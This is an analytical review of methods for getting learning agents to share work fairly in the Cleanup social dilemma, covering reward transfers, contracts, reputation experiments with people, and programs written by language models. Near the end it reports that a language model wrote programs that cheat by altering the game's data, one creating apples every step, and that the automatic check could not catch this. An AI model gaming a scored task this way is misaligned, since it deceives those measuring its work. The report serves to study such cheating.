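Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, criticise LIO for creating reward in this way. In their method, LASE, an agent gives away part of its own reward, so the group's total stays the same. The share depends on how much the other agent's latest action helped the giver:

share = (expected return after the action − average over the other's possible actions) / ((N − 1) × range)

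The range is the difference between the giver's expected returns under the other agent's best and worst actions. Suppose that, in a group of four, a harvester's expected return ranges from 2 to 8 depending on another agent's action, with an average of 4. If the other agent cleans and the expected return becomes 7, the harvester gives that agent (7 − 4)/(3 × 6), or a sixth, of its reward on that step. If the action makes the harvester worse off than average, the share is zero.

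Kong and colleagues tested four LASE agents on an 8 by 8 map. In the run they show in detail, one agent did all the cleaning and ate no apples. It received the most gifts, which narrowed the gap between it and the others. The equality score was 0.802. With one of four agents at zero, the score for apples alone could not exceed 0.75, so the reported score must include the gifts if the roles were similar in the other runs.

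Agents trained on the group's total reward scored only 0.496. Two of these four agents got nothing, so this score seems to count apples before any sharing. Comparing it with LASE's score therefore overstates LASE's advantage. The next table adds the totals from a larger version with eight agents and 150-step episodes.

| Method | Equality score, four agents | Total reward, eight agents |
|---|---|---|
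| LASE | 0.802 | 56.5 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.708 | 20.8 |
| LIO | 0.545 | 1.3 |
| Social influence | 0.892 | 3.5 |
| Selfish | 0.824 | 0.1 |

The selfish agents scored higher on equality than the LASE agents because all the selfish agents got almost no reward. LIO succeeded with two agents but nearly failed with eight, so its success with two is weak evidence of how it performs in larger groups. Kong and colleagues note that a designer has to set the scale of LIO's incentives by hand, which makes the method hard to apply to a new game.

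In another experiment, one LASE agent played with three selfish learners. Its gifts led one of them to clean, while the other three agents, including the LASE agent, gathered apples. When the LASE agent was replaced with one that valued the group's total reward, that agent did all the cleaning and got nothing.

### Shares in another agent's reward

An agent can also acquire a stake in another's future reward instead of receiving a payment for each action. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* and *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) both point out that paying for actions is complicated because a full plan must specify a payment for every combination of actions in every state. A stake needs only one number per pair of agents.

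Kölle and colleagues borrowed the idea from the stock market. Suppose each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before owns half of the other's reward. If one defects while the other cooperates, both get −1.5, which is worse than the −1 each gets from mutual cooperation. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. But the players learned to defect when they could choose in each round whether to share and both had to agree. They cooperated when they could build up holdings by trading 10% or 50% of their rewards at a time.

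For Cleanup, the researchers moved the decision to the start of each episode. Each of two agents proposes what percentage of its own reward to keep, in steps of 20. The higher proposal applies to both, so either agent can prevent sharing by choosing 100%. If one proposes 40% and the other 80%, each keeps 80% of its own reward and receives 20% of the other's. A harvester that eats 100 apples would end with 80 and the cleaner with 20, for a G of 0.3.

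The agents divided the work, but the map made the roles easy to find. One agent always started in the river and the other near the apples. The agent by the river also became the cleaner under LIO and when the designer split all rewards equally, so the experiment provides little evidence about how identical agents take on different roles. The pair's joint reward reached only about 11, and Kölle and colleagues were unsure whether it was stable.

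Another experiment used three agents. One of them learned to clean when the agents could share rewards. LIO produced no clear strategy, and agents with neither method did not clean.

Agents trade shares of their rewards one for one, regardless of what the shares are worth. When a harvester and a cleaner exchange 20% of their rewards, the harvester gives up a fifth of its apples and receives nothing in exchange, because the cleaner earns no reward of its own. The harvester gains only because its share gives the cleaner an incentive to clean. Kölle and colleagues suggest a broker that sets prices, but they did not test one.

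### Learning who shares with whom

Li and colleagues' method, RESVO, uses each agent's pattern of reward sharing to describe its role. The name refers to social value orientation, which RESVO represents as a set of weights instead of an angle. Each agent learns what fraction of its reward to assign to every agent, including itself. As in LIO, it adjusts these fractions to increase the reward it will get from the game once the others have updated their policies.

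The method adds three features to keep roles stable:

- Each agent's policy takes as input the fractions that the agent receives, so an agent that receives a different pattern of rewards can learn to behave differently.
- A limit on the rank of the table of fractions restricts how many independent patterns it can contain. The designer chose a limit of two for Cleanup, for cleaners and pickers.
- A further training term makes an agent's role predictable from its past behaviour, which discourages rapid switching.

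The fractions an agent assigns don't have to add up to 1, so a harvester could keep all of its 100 points while the program credits the cleaner with another 50. RESVO, like LIO, therefore does not guarantee that an agent loses the points it gives away.

Li and colleagues compared RESVO with LIO, D3C and LToS, an earlier method that learns sharing weights and policies together. They used two agents on the 10 by 10 map and ten agents on a 48 by 18 map.

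| Method | Two agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| RESVO | One cleans steadily, and the harvester shares with it | About twice LIO's reward |
| LIO | One cleans, but the amount varies a lot | A reasonable number of cleaners, but different agents clean in different runs |
| D3C and LToS | Hardly any cleaning | More consistent roles than LIO, but too few cleaners |

With two agents, LIO's cleaner also paid the harvester, although the harvester already had nearly all the apples. RESVO's payments went mainly from the harvester to the cleaner. The researchers call RESVO's division of labour "static" and LIO's "dynamic", and argue that constant payments between all agents make LIO's roles unstable.

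The evidence for this is weaker with ten agents than with two. Li and colleagues counted how often each numbered agent became a cleaner in ten runs with different random seeds. The numbering is arbitrary in each run, so variation in these counts is not evidence that agents swap jobs within a run. The evidence for higher reward is clearer, and D3C and LToS also improved when the researchers added RESVO's role features to them.

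RESVO's performance also depends on the designer's estimate of the number of roles. With ten agents, it worked well when the rank limit was two, three or four, but much worse when the limit was too low or too high. Li and colleagues acknowledge that fixed roles may be unfair, because some agents earn less from the game than others.

### Contracts with a price per piece of waste

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets agents agree on payments before an episode starts. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. In Cleanup, the contract sets a payment of up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste an agent clears. The payments are zero-sum, and the other agents split them equally, each losing its share from its own reward.

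The group of five with two cleaners and three agents that eat 100 apples each shows how such a price affects incomes. If one new piece of waste appears every two steps, as in the 2018 game, each cleaner would clear about 250 pieces in 1,000 steps. Each cleaner also pays a quarter of the other cleaner's wages.

| Price per piece | Each cleaner's income | Each harvester's income | G |
|---|---|---|---|
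| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 18.75 | 87.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 37.5 | 75 | 0.15 |
| 0.32 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Equal incomes would require a price above the experiment's limit. The workload Gini is 0.6 at every price.

The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents. In Cleanup, ordinary training with contracts worked less well as groups grew, because agents settled on a contract before they had learned how to behave under it. The researchers therefore split training into two phases. Agents first learned to play under randomly chosen contracts, then kept those policies while learning which contracts to propose and accept. With this method, groups of all three sizes earned at least as much in total as agents under a central controller trained for the whole group.

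Christoffersen and colleagues reported only totals, so their results do not show how evenly the agents shared the work or the income. More recent tests of contracts include *CoopEval* (2026), which offers contracts to language models in one-shot games that are much simpler than Cleanup.

### Who sets the price

In LIO and LASE, the payer decides how much to pay, and the cleaner can respond only by changing how much it cleans. LIO agents cannot refuse a payment. With reward shares, the more reluctant agent sets the amount. This will often be the harvester, because it has more to give up.

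Contracts give power to the agent that proposes them. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if agents see the whole state of the game and can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every stable outcome maximises the group's total reward. In the same proof, the proposer keeps the entire gain, leaving the others no better off than without a contract.

If nobody would eat without a contract, the proposer in a group of five would end up with everything, and G would be 0.8, twice its value in the group with two unpaid cleaners. A narrow limit on the price prevents this, but Christoffersen and colleagues warn that limiting transfers may reduce the total. Letting several agents propose contracts does not solve the problem either, because it no longer guarantees the best total.

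Payments can also fail when the value of an apple changes. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma by the same factor, which leaves the players' best choices unchanged. LIO agents cooperated under the original payoffs but not the new ones, because the size of their payments depends on the scale of the rewards.

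Altmann and colleagues instead set payments from differences in reward. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward, and each neighbour replies with the difference between that reward and the neighbour's own average. If one agent has earned 1 point and its neighbour averages 0.1, then 0.9 points move from the first to the second. This is zero-sum with two agents, but in a group of five where only one agent reports a reward, the formula takes 0.9 from that agent and gives 0.9 to each of the other four, so it creates reward as LIO does.

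### Enforcing payment

All these methods rely on a program that changes the agents' rewards automatically, so a harvester cannot promise to pay and then refuse. Christoffersen and colleagues state that contracts cannot be broken in their setting. They also cite a proof that voluntary gifts cannot change which outcomes are stable among selfish players, because a player that has already benefited has no reason to pay. Binding agreements can change which outcomes are stable, so contracts depend on enforcement.

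Enforcement also requires a measure of the work. LIO's harvester sometimes paid for shots that removed no waste, and paying for each piece of waste removed avoids this. But agents clear about as many pieces in a fairly dirty river as in a clean one, so paying per piece gives them little reason to keep waste low. A contract based on the level of waste would give them more reason to do so.

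## People and reputation-seeking agents

A group can discourage free-riding without payments if its members can see who has cleaned the river. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Deep reinforcement learning models the emergent dynamics of human cooperation*, with groups of five people playing Cleanup and with agents that had an intrinsic reward for keeping up with their peers. People and agents cleaned more and earned more when they could see everyone's contributions. The agents also clearly took turns at the river. Hughes and colleagues (2025) later reinterpreted the same data more cautiously, but the evidence that people took turns is weaker than either paper suggests.

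### Twenty-four groups of five

The researchers recruited 120 people through University College London and divided them into 24 groups of five. Each group played 14 episodes of about two minutes, seven in each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other four players all looked the same, and participants saw a bar only for their own cleaning. Half the groups played the identifiable condition first, and the other half played the anonymous condition first.

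Participants received £15 plus half a penny per point, up to a maximum bonus of £30, and they earned £30.85 on average. An apple was worth one point. One passage in the 2025 paper gives a point for every two apples, but the tutorial and the average pay both fit one point per apple. Players could also fine one another. Each time, the player who issued the fine lost 4 points and the target lost 40.

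| | Cleaning steps per group | Collective return |
|---|---|---|
| People, anonymous | 337 | 982 |
| People, identifiable | 396 | 1,227 |
| Agents, anonymous | 299 | 339 |
| Agents, identifiable | 422 | 604 |

When players were identifiable, human groups cleaned 18% more and earned 25% more, while the agents cleaned 41% more and earned 78% more. Scores for people and agents are not directly comparable, because the human episodes had twice as many steps and faster apple growth.

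Anonymous groups still earned 80% as much as identifiable ones, so Hughes and colleagues (2025) overstate the effect when they conclude that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation. Anonymous groups averaged 982 apples, well above the roughly 550 per group (about 110 per player) in episodes where cooperation failed, with every player cleaning for fewer than 76 steps.

People's behaviour also stabilised quickly. Group scores did not change significantly between the first and last episodes of either condition, although each comparison covered only 12 groups.

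### The penalty for falling behind

The agents were reinforcement learners with separate networks and a memory. The researchers trained 120 of them for each condition, drawing five at random for every episode, and then tested 24 groups in seven episodes each. An agent's reward was the sum of its game reward and this intrinsic reward:

r_intrinsic = −α × max(c̄ − c_self, 0) − β × max(c_self − c̄, 0)

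Here c_self is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. The first term penalises an agent for cleaning less than average, and the second for cleaning more than average while others take advantage of it. Each agent had its own α, between 2.4 and 3.0, and its own β, between 0.16 and 0.20, so the penalty for cleaning less than average was about 15 times the penalty for cleaning more than average by the same amount.

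The cleaning score fades with time:

c(t) = 0.97 × c(t − 1) + q(t)

The value of q is 1 if the agent cleaned on that step and 0 otherwise. A cleaning step loses half its weight after 23 steps and 95% after 100, so cleaning done early in the episode soon counts for little.

Both terms push contributions closer together. The first pulls low contributors up towards the average, and the second, which is much weaker, pulls high contributors down. If all five agents have the same score, even zero, none is penalised, so the formula gives an idle group no reason to start cleaning. But once one agent cleans, perhaps by accident, the other four fall below the average and have a strong reason to clean too.

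Hughes and colleagues (2025) base the formula on competitive altruism, the theory that people compete to appear more generous than their peers. The formula captures only part of that theory, because an agent that cleans more than everyone else receives a slightly negative intrinsic reward.

The researchers also write that the intrinsic reward is small compared with the reward from apples, and that its main effect is to help agents discover cleaning. The small size is hard to reconcile with the formula as printed. Suppose one agent cleans for ten steps in a row while the others eat. Its score rises to 8.75 and the average to 1.75, so with α = 2.7 each of the others loses about 4.7 points per step. The average agent in the identifiable condition earned about 0.12 points per step from the game. In the researchers' statistical test, intrinsic reward was significantly lower than extrinsic reward,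 but intrinsic reward is never positive, so this does not show that the penalties were small. The researchers may have scaled the scores in a step that the formula leaves out.

### What anonymity meant for the agents

Anonymous agents had the same kind of intrinsic reward but poor information about the others' cleaning. The two papers report identical statistics but describe this information differently. Hughes and colleagues (2025) write that they added substantial noise to it, while McKee and colleagues (2021) write that agents received information only about others within nine cells. Under the second description, an agent in the orchard might not register the cleaners at the river, and so might not notice that it had cleaned less than they had.

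In either case, the researchers weakened the signal that the intrinsic reward depends on, so it is unsurprising that the agents then cleaned less. The human result is more informative because nobody programmed the participants to care about the bars.

### Measuring turns

To measure turn-taking, the researchers listed the players in the order they entered the river. They gave each entry a value based on how many turns others had taken since that player's last one: 1 for none, 0.75 for one, 0.5 for two, 0.25 for three, and 0 for four or more. The turn-taking score is 1 minus the average of these values. It is 0 if the same player takes every turn and 1 if all five rotate in a fixed order.

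| | Turn-taking score |
|---|---|
| People, anonymous | 0.58 |
| People, identifiable | 0.62 |
| Agents, anonymous | 0.56 |
| Agents, identifiable | 0.75 |

Both increases were statistically significant, but the scores are easier to interpret if we know what a group would score without coordination. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue in *The Coordination Gap* that researchers should always compare turn-taking with random play, and neither Cleanup paper does. The next table gives the scores implied by the definition if some members enter the river equally often and the rest never do. It ignores the first few entries of an episode.

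| Members who enter the river | Score in random order | Score in strict rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1 |

Five people who entered the river equally often in random order would score 0.59, almost the same as the human groups in either condition. The human scores are therefore good evidence that most members visited the river, but not that they followed a rota. The identifiable agents scored 0.75, clearly above the random level.

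The scores also make it unlikely that groups usually had fixed roles. A group with three or fewer cleaners cannot score above 0.5, however well they alternate, and all four averages are higher than that. But the measure counts visits rather than work, so a player who visits for three steps counts as much as one who stays for a hundred.

Groups with higher turn-taking scores earned more. In the researchers' analysis, turn-taking accounted for 71 of the 245 extra points that identifiable human groups earned, and for 124 of the agents' 265. This does not prove that the order of turns mattered, because the score also rises when more members visit the river, and a group with more cleaners may earn more just by keeping the river cleaner.

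### Measuring territories

To test whether groups divided the river into territories instead, the researchers counted how many members had visited each cell of it that anyone had entered. They borrowed the rest of the calculation from ecology, where a similar index measures how much the species in different places overlap. With five players and many cells, the formula simplifies to

territoriality = 1 / average number of members who visited each cell

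If no two members ever enter the same cell, the score is 1. If all five visit every cell, it is 0.2. (Both papers give 0 as the score for identical territories, but the formula cannot produce it.)

Human groups scored 0.42 when anonymous and 0.36 when identifiable, meaning that between two and three members typically visited each cell. The agents' score fell from 0.58 when anonymous to 0.42 when identifiable. People and agents both overlapped more when their contributions were visible, and the researchers conclude that neither relied on territories.

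A flaw in the index affects this comparison. An agent that does all the cleaning scores 1 because nobody else enters its cells, even though it has no neighbours to share a border with. The higher scores in the anonymous condition could therefore mean that fewer members visited the river or that they made shorter visits. The low scores in the identifiable condition are still good evidence against strict territories.

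### Inequality between members

The researchers divided each episode into ten periods and used the Gini formula to measure how evenly the group's cleaning was spread across them. When contributions were visible, the score, 1 minus the Gini coefficient, rose from 0.84 to 0.85 for people and from 0.84 to 0.87 for agents. A group in which one member cleans steadily throughout would also score close to 1. Neither paper reports a Gini coefficient for how apples or cleaning were distributed among members.

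The best evidence on inequality among the human players comes from a comparison within groups. For each step a player cleaned beyond the group's average, they ate about one apple fewer than the average member. Someone who cleaned for 50 extra steps would eat about 48 fewer apples, or a fifth of the average score in the identifiable condition. Groups that averaged one more cleaning step per member ate 3.7 more apples per person. Unequal cleaning thus led to unequal rewards, but the papers do not establish how unequal the cleaning was or whether making contributions visible made it more equal.

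### How much equality the reward builds in

Visible contributions make fixed roles harder to sustain. A harvester that never cleans falls behind in contributions as soon as another agent cleans, and stays behind for as long as the cleaner continues. The scores also help agents keep a rota, because they record who has worked recently, and an agent in the orchard can see from its low score that its turn has come.

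For the agents, however, the researchers built this pressure into the reward. How strongly it favours turn-taking depends on the length of the turns. Suppose the five agents take turns cleaning, one at a time, and switch after a fixed number of steps. The table compares this group's total penalty with that of a group in which one agent does all the cleaning. In both groups, all agents have the same α and β and can see every score.

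| Length of each turn | Total penalty, compared with one permanent cleaner |
|---|---|
| 200 steps | 90% |
| 50 steps | 63% |
| 10 steps | 19% |
| 1 step | 2% |

In all four rotas, each agent does a fifth of the cleaning over a full cycle. But with 200-step turns, the penalty is nearly as high as with a permanent cleaner, because the scores fade long before an agent's next turn. The reward therefore encourages equal cleaning within the most recent few dozen steps rather than across the whole episode. Very short turns are impractical because agents would spend most of their time walking between the river and the orchard, so they have to compromise on turn length.

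The equality term in the reward encourages agents to share the work, but it does not determine whether they take turns or divide the river into territories. Five agents that clean separate stretches at the same rate would also have equal scores and incur no penalty.

### Why turns and not territories

Hughes and colleagues (2025) suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn than keeping to territories. When a cleaner comes back from the river, fewer apples will soon grow unless another agent goes. An agent in the orchard can see the cleaner return, and this link is reliable enough for it to learn when to clean. Territories are harder to discover by accident, because an agent that moves at random is unlikely to stay in one small area, and five agents are even less likely to do so at once.

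The researchers connect this to Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, a solution that people choose over others because it stands out. They propose that for learning agents, the solution that stands out is the one that is easiest to learn. People don't start by moving at random, but they may have learned from other video games to explore the whole map.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. One test would be to change the map so that agents in the orchard cannot see anyone leaving the river. If the explanation is right, turn-taking should become less common. Another would be to start each agent at a different part of the river, which should make territories easier to find.

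### Reputation without a comparison

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva gave ten agents in Harvest an intrinsic reward for the level of their own reputation, which ranged from −1 to 1, without comparing it with their peers' reputations. An agent's reputation fell if others saw it eat one of the last two apples in view, or fire its time-out beam at an agent in good standing. It rose if they saw the agent stand next to such an apple without eating it. Agents also lowered the reputations of all nearby agents when there were no apples in sight.

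The agents formed these opinions from what they saw, and the researchers varied how widely the agents shared them. In every version, the average return ended above 110 apples, compared with about 50 without reputations. Sharing opinions with the whole group gave the highest return and the most sustainable harvest, but also the lowest equality score. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation became a target for everyone, and that repeated time-outs gave it little chance to recover. When agents shared opinions only with others within five cells, most of the gain remained and equality stayed high.

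Reputation does not always make rewards equal. In the Harvest experiment, all ten agents could have a perfect reputation, but nothing penalised them for having different ones. The Cleanup agents had to match one another's contributions to avoid penalties. The comparison is loose, because the games differ and the Harvest equality score is based on apples eaten, while the Cleanup reward concerns work.

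Designers can also let agents learn what a good reputation is. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents used only game rewards to learn how to judge one another, though only in simpler games played in pairs.

### Whether reputation was the cause

McKee and colleagues (2021) attribute the human results to a motivation for reputation. A questionnaire that participants filled in afterwards gives some support for this. On a seven-point scale, participants' concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.0 in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one. About 94% reported paying attention to the five bars.

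But the identifiable condition changed several things at once. The bars showed a player in the orchard whether anyone was cleaning, which would help even a group that did not care about reputation. The colours let players fine a particular free-rider and recognise that player later. The experiment cannot separate these effects, because the colours and the bars always appeared together.

Hughes and colleagues (2025) do not claim that reputation necessarily explains human cooperation in Cleanup, and they accept that other models might fit the results. But they argue that earlier models, such as inequity aversion, would not predict an effect of anonymity because those models do not depend on players' identities.

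This argument is weaker than it looks, because their own intrinsic reward uses only an agent's own contribution and the group's average, so it does not depend on identities either. Inequity-averse agents similarly need information about others' rewards, and noise in that information might well reduce their cooperation too. Equal work is not specific to reputation, since Mohamed and colleagues found it among agents that compared only rewards and expected future rewards.

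A third condition could help distinguish these explanations. Players would all look alike, but each player's screen would show the group's average cleaning next to their own. Agents would then get the same penalties from the formula as in the identifiable condition, so they should clean about as much. If people cleaned less, being recognised would matter to them in a way the model leaves out.

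## Programs written by language models

A language model can also write the agents' policy as an ordinary computer program, test it in the game and revise it. *Cooperation and Exploitation in LLM Policy Synthesis for Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Gallego, 2026) tried this with ten agents in Cleanup, and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) compared two objectives. When the objective was to maximise total reward, the best program always sent the same agents to the river first. When it was to maximise the return of the worst-off agent, most of the best programs rotated the cleaning. Total reward under this second objective was about 1% lower with one language model and 18% lower with another.

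### Writing, testing and revising

Both papers use the same basic loop:

1. The language model reads a description of the game and writes a function in the programming language Python. The function takes the complete state of the game and an agent's number, from 0 to 9, and returns that agent's next action.
2. An automatic check rejects programs that crash or use forbidden operations, such as reading files. The model then tries again.
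3. All ten agents run the same function in several episodes of 1,000 steps.
4. The model receives its program and the results, and writes a new version.

The language model's weights never change, and the agents do not learn during play. They can still take different roles because the function has access to each agent's number, just as an identity number lets agents that share a network behave differently.

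In this version of Cleanup, each shot of the cleaning beam takes 1 point from the agent that fires it, so an agent that only cleans ends up with a negative reward rather than zero. Gallego measures the total reward by efficiency (U), and a U of 1 here means 1,000 points per episode, or 100 per agent.

In the earlier paper, the models' first programs did poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged a U of 0.45 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged −1.01, so Sonnet's groups lost points overall. Three rounds of revision made both averages clearly positive.

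### Showing the model an equality score

The earlier paper varied the feedback the model received on its program's results. In some runs the model saw only the average reward, while in others it also saw measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, with a definition of each. The model was always told to maximise average reward.

| Model writing the program | Results shown | U | E |
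|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reward only | 1.79 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reward and social measures | 2.75 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reward only | 1.14 | −0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reward and social measures | 1.37 | 0.09 |

(E can be negative here because some returns are.)

Gallego suggests that seeing the equality score encouraged the models to balance the roles. The programs printed in the paper only partly support this. In the program written from rewards alone, just four of the ten agents ever clean. Agent 0 starts when waste covers more than 15% of the river, agent 5 at 20%, agent 1 at 40% and agent 6 at 45%. The program written with the social measures spreads the work among more agents, with the number of cleaners rising from none to seven as pollution increases. But the agents do not take turns. The cleaners are always the lowest-numbered agents, so agent 0 cleans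 whenever any agent does, and agents 7, 8 and 9 never clean.

The larger total may also explain much of the rise in E for Gemini. If the gaps between agents had stayed the same while U rose from 1.79 to 2.75, E would still have risen from 0.13 to about 0.43, and that rise is roughly three quarters of the actual increase. Each average comes from only three runs, and the ranges overlap.

### Aiming for the highest total

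The later paper added a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, as a researcher. It edits the instructions, feedback and helper functions that the program-writing model receives, and sets how many revisions that model makes. It keeps an edit only if the resulting program scores higher on the chosen objective in separate test episodes.

The two objectives were U and the lowest return of any agent, known as maximin, which is the limit of α-fairness as α tends to infinity. Gallego ran each objective twice with Gemini 3.1 Pro and twice with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for eight runs in Cleanup.

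The best program for total reward came from Gemini. It chooses the cleaners from the level of pollution:

| Share of the river covered by waste | Agents that clean |
|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 0 and 1 |
| 5% to 15% | 0 to 2 |
| 15% to 25% | 0 to 4 |
| 25% to 35% | 0 to 6 |
| More than 35% | All ten |

The number of cleaners depends on the state of the river, but agents always join in the same order. Agents 0 and 1 are therefore always assigned to clean, while agents 7, 8 and 9 clean only in an emergency.

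This program reached U = 3.25, an average of 325 points per agent, with E = 0.61. The worst-off agent scored −182, but would have scored 0 by standing still for the whole episode.

### Aiming for the worst-off agent

Gemini's best program under maximin rotates the cleaners. Every 50 steps, it recalculates a role number for each agent:

role = (agent number + number of completed 50-step shifts) mod 10

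"Mod 10" means the remainder after dividing by 10. An agent cleans if its role number is 1, 4 or 8, and otherwise harvests. Agent 0, for example, cleans during steps 50–99, 200–249 and 400–449, and the pattern repeats after step 500. Three agents clean at any moment, and each agent cleans for 300 steps over the episode. Each cleaner has its own third of the river, and each harvester has its own strip of the orchard.

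The program reached U = 3.19 and E = 0.98. The worst-off agent scored 296, only 23 points below the average.

Sonnet's two maximin runs produced different solutions. One program rotates two cleaners at a time, so each agent is on duty for 200 steps, mostly in stretches of 100. All ten agents clean if waste reaches 40% of the river. Despite equal shifts, the average agent earned 293 points and the worst-off earned 154, with E = 0.83.

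In the other program, all ten agents clean together instead of following a rota. They start when waste exceeds 22% of the river and go back to harvesting when it falls below 8%. The worst-off agent scored 200, more than under Sonnet's rota, but U was lower, at about 2.2, judging from the average of the two runs. A lower total is expected because nobody harvests while all the agents are cleaning.

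The next table gives averages over two runs. It adds Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model that Gallego tested once with each objective.

| Model writing the program | Objective | U | E | Worst-off agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total reward | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total reward | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
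| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Total reward | 0.87 | −1.11 | −371 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Worst-off agent | 1.71 | 0.94 | 137 |

### What fairness cost

The total was about 1% lower with Gemini's fairer programs. This fits the earlier estimate that agents lose only a few per cent of their time walking to and from their shifts. Sharing the work does not increase the points lost to cleaning, since each shot deducts 1 point from whoever fires it.

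Gallego attributes the increase in equality to the rotation alone, but Gemini's two best programs differ in other ways too. The fixed-order program uses between two and ten cleaners, while the rotating one always uses three, and they search for waste differently. Changing one line of the fixed-order program, to replace the agent's number with the rotating role number, would better isolate the effect of rotation.

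Sonnet's average loss of 18% combines a loss of about 6% for the rota and about 29% for the program in which everyone cleans at once, both measured against Sonnet's average under the other objective. Gallego attributes the loss to Sonnet's greater difficulty in turning hints about coordination into working code.

Gemma's total nearly doubled when the objective was the worst-off agent. Gallego suggests that the fairness objective pushed the researcher model towards simple coordination rules, such as rotating duties, which also helped the group as a whole. A single run per objective is weak evidence, but switching the objective from the total to the worst-off agent also raised U from 1.34 to 1.76 for Gemini with GEPA, an existing method that improves only the instructions.

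In one maximin run of GEPA with Sonnet, all the agents cleaned and none ate, so they lost almost equal amounts (U = −2.87, E = 1.00).

### Where the rota came from

The rotation came from the researcher model rather than the program-writing models. In Gemini's best maximin run, the researcher model had put a nearly complete formula for it into the instructions, along with a warning never to assign permanent cleaners. It also added an alert that appeared whenever the worst-off agent's return was negative. The interesting result is therefore what the researcher model wrote under each objective.

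The language model's instructions were the same in every run except for the name of the game and the objective. They suggested assigning roles but did not mention rotation. The model wrote an explicit fairness rule in all four runs with the maximin objective and in none of the four where the objective was the total. If the objective made no difference and the four rules were distributed at random among the eight runs, the probability of this result would be 1 in 70.

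All the runs used Claude Opus 4.6 as the researcher, which Gallego names as the study's main limitation. Duty rotas also probably appeared in the model's training text. The experiment therefore shows that the objective led the model to use a known solution, which is a weaker result than if it had discovered one.

Gallego also concludes that fairness needs special rules when some agents bear the burden, as in Cleanup, but follows from efficiency when all face the same temptation. The evidence for the second claim comes from Gathering, where programs for four agents divided the map into territories and scored at least 0.94 on equality, even though equality was not a stated goal. Harvest would be a better test, because apples in Gathering return on a fixed timer however many the agents eat, so the agents have no need to hold back.

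### Reading roles from the code

McKee and colleagues had to infer turn-taking from players' movements, but a program's rule can be read directly from its code. For example, the code of Gemini's rotating program is enough to work out that it assigns exactly three cleaners at a time and the same number of shifts to every agent. Reading the code can also identify roles that statistics could hide. Agent 9 in the fixed-order program is a reserve cleaner, but if the river never becomes more than 35% polluted, a count of its cleaning would make it look like a pure free-rider.

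In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for such programs in general, on the grounds that neural policies are hard to interpret, trust or debug. They report that policies written by a language model perform competitively and are readable.

Reading the code also helps to catch cheating. The programs in Gallego's set-up have direct access to the game's data, and the automatic check cannot distinguish reading the data from changing them. In the earlier paper, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote five cheating programs on request, including one that created apples at every step. That program gave the group a U of 5.99 against simple opponents, higher than any program that didn't cheat. For the later paper, Gallego inspected the final instructions, feedback and helper functions from all 12 runs and found no such tricks.

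A program shows which agents are on duty, but not how much each one cleans or earns. An agent may spend part of its shift walking, or find little waste to remove. Sonnet's rota gave every agent equal shifts, but one still earned about half the average return. In the fixed-order program, the time each agent spends cleaning depends on how dirty the river gets, so the program has to be run to measure it. Gallego reports rewards but not the amount each agent cleaned.

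### One author for ten agents

Gallego's set-up avoids the problems that make turn-taking hard for separate learners. Each agent's number and a step counter determine whose turn it is, and no agent can skip its turn, because one author decides what all ten agents do.

Gallego acknowledges this and describes the task as scheduling rather than a dilemma among self-interested agents. The fixed-order program shows the difference most clearly, because no selfish agent would choose a role that ends with −182 points when it could get 0 by doing nothing. The rota is more attractive, but an agent that skipped a shift would still avoid the penalty for cleaning and could eat more apples. Neither paper tests what happens if one agent runs a program that never cleans while the other nine follow the rota.

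Roles can also emerge when no single author writes all the agents' policies. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained small language models that chose their own actions in Cleanup. When the models shared a reward but had separate trainable weights, they divided into cleaners and eaters without being assigned those roles.

Cooperation is harder when each program serves a different user. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three language models write thousands of programs for games much simpler than Cleanup. The models wrote half the programs under instructions to be selfish and half under instructions to serve the group. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever earned more.

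| Game | Share of the possible gain, groups of 4 | Share of the possible gain, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster if at least half contribute | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Selfish instructions spread to more than 80% of users when the groups had 64 members. The disaster game also shows how much a common author helps in assigning roles. The group does best if exactly half its members contribute, but each program receives only the number of contributors from the last round, and programs written to serve the group tended to contribute too often. A single author could have told the first 32 agents to contribute and the other 32 to keep their money.

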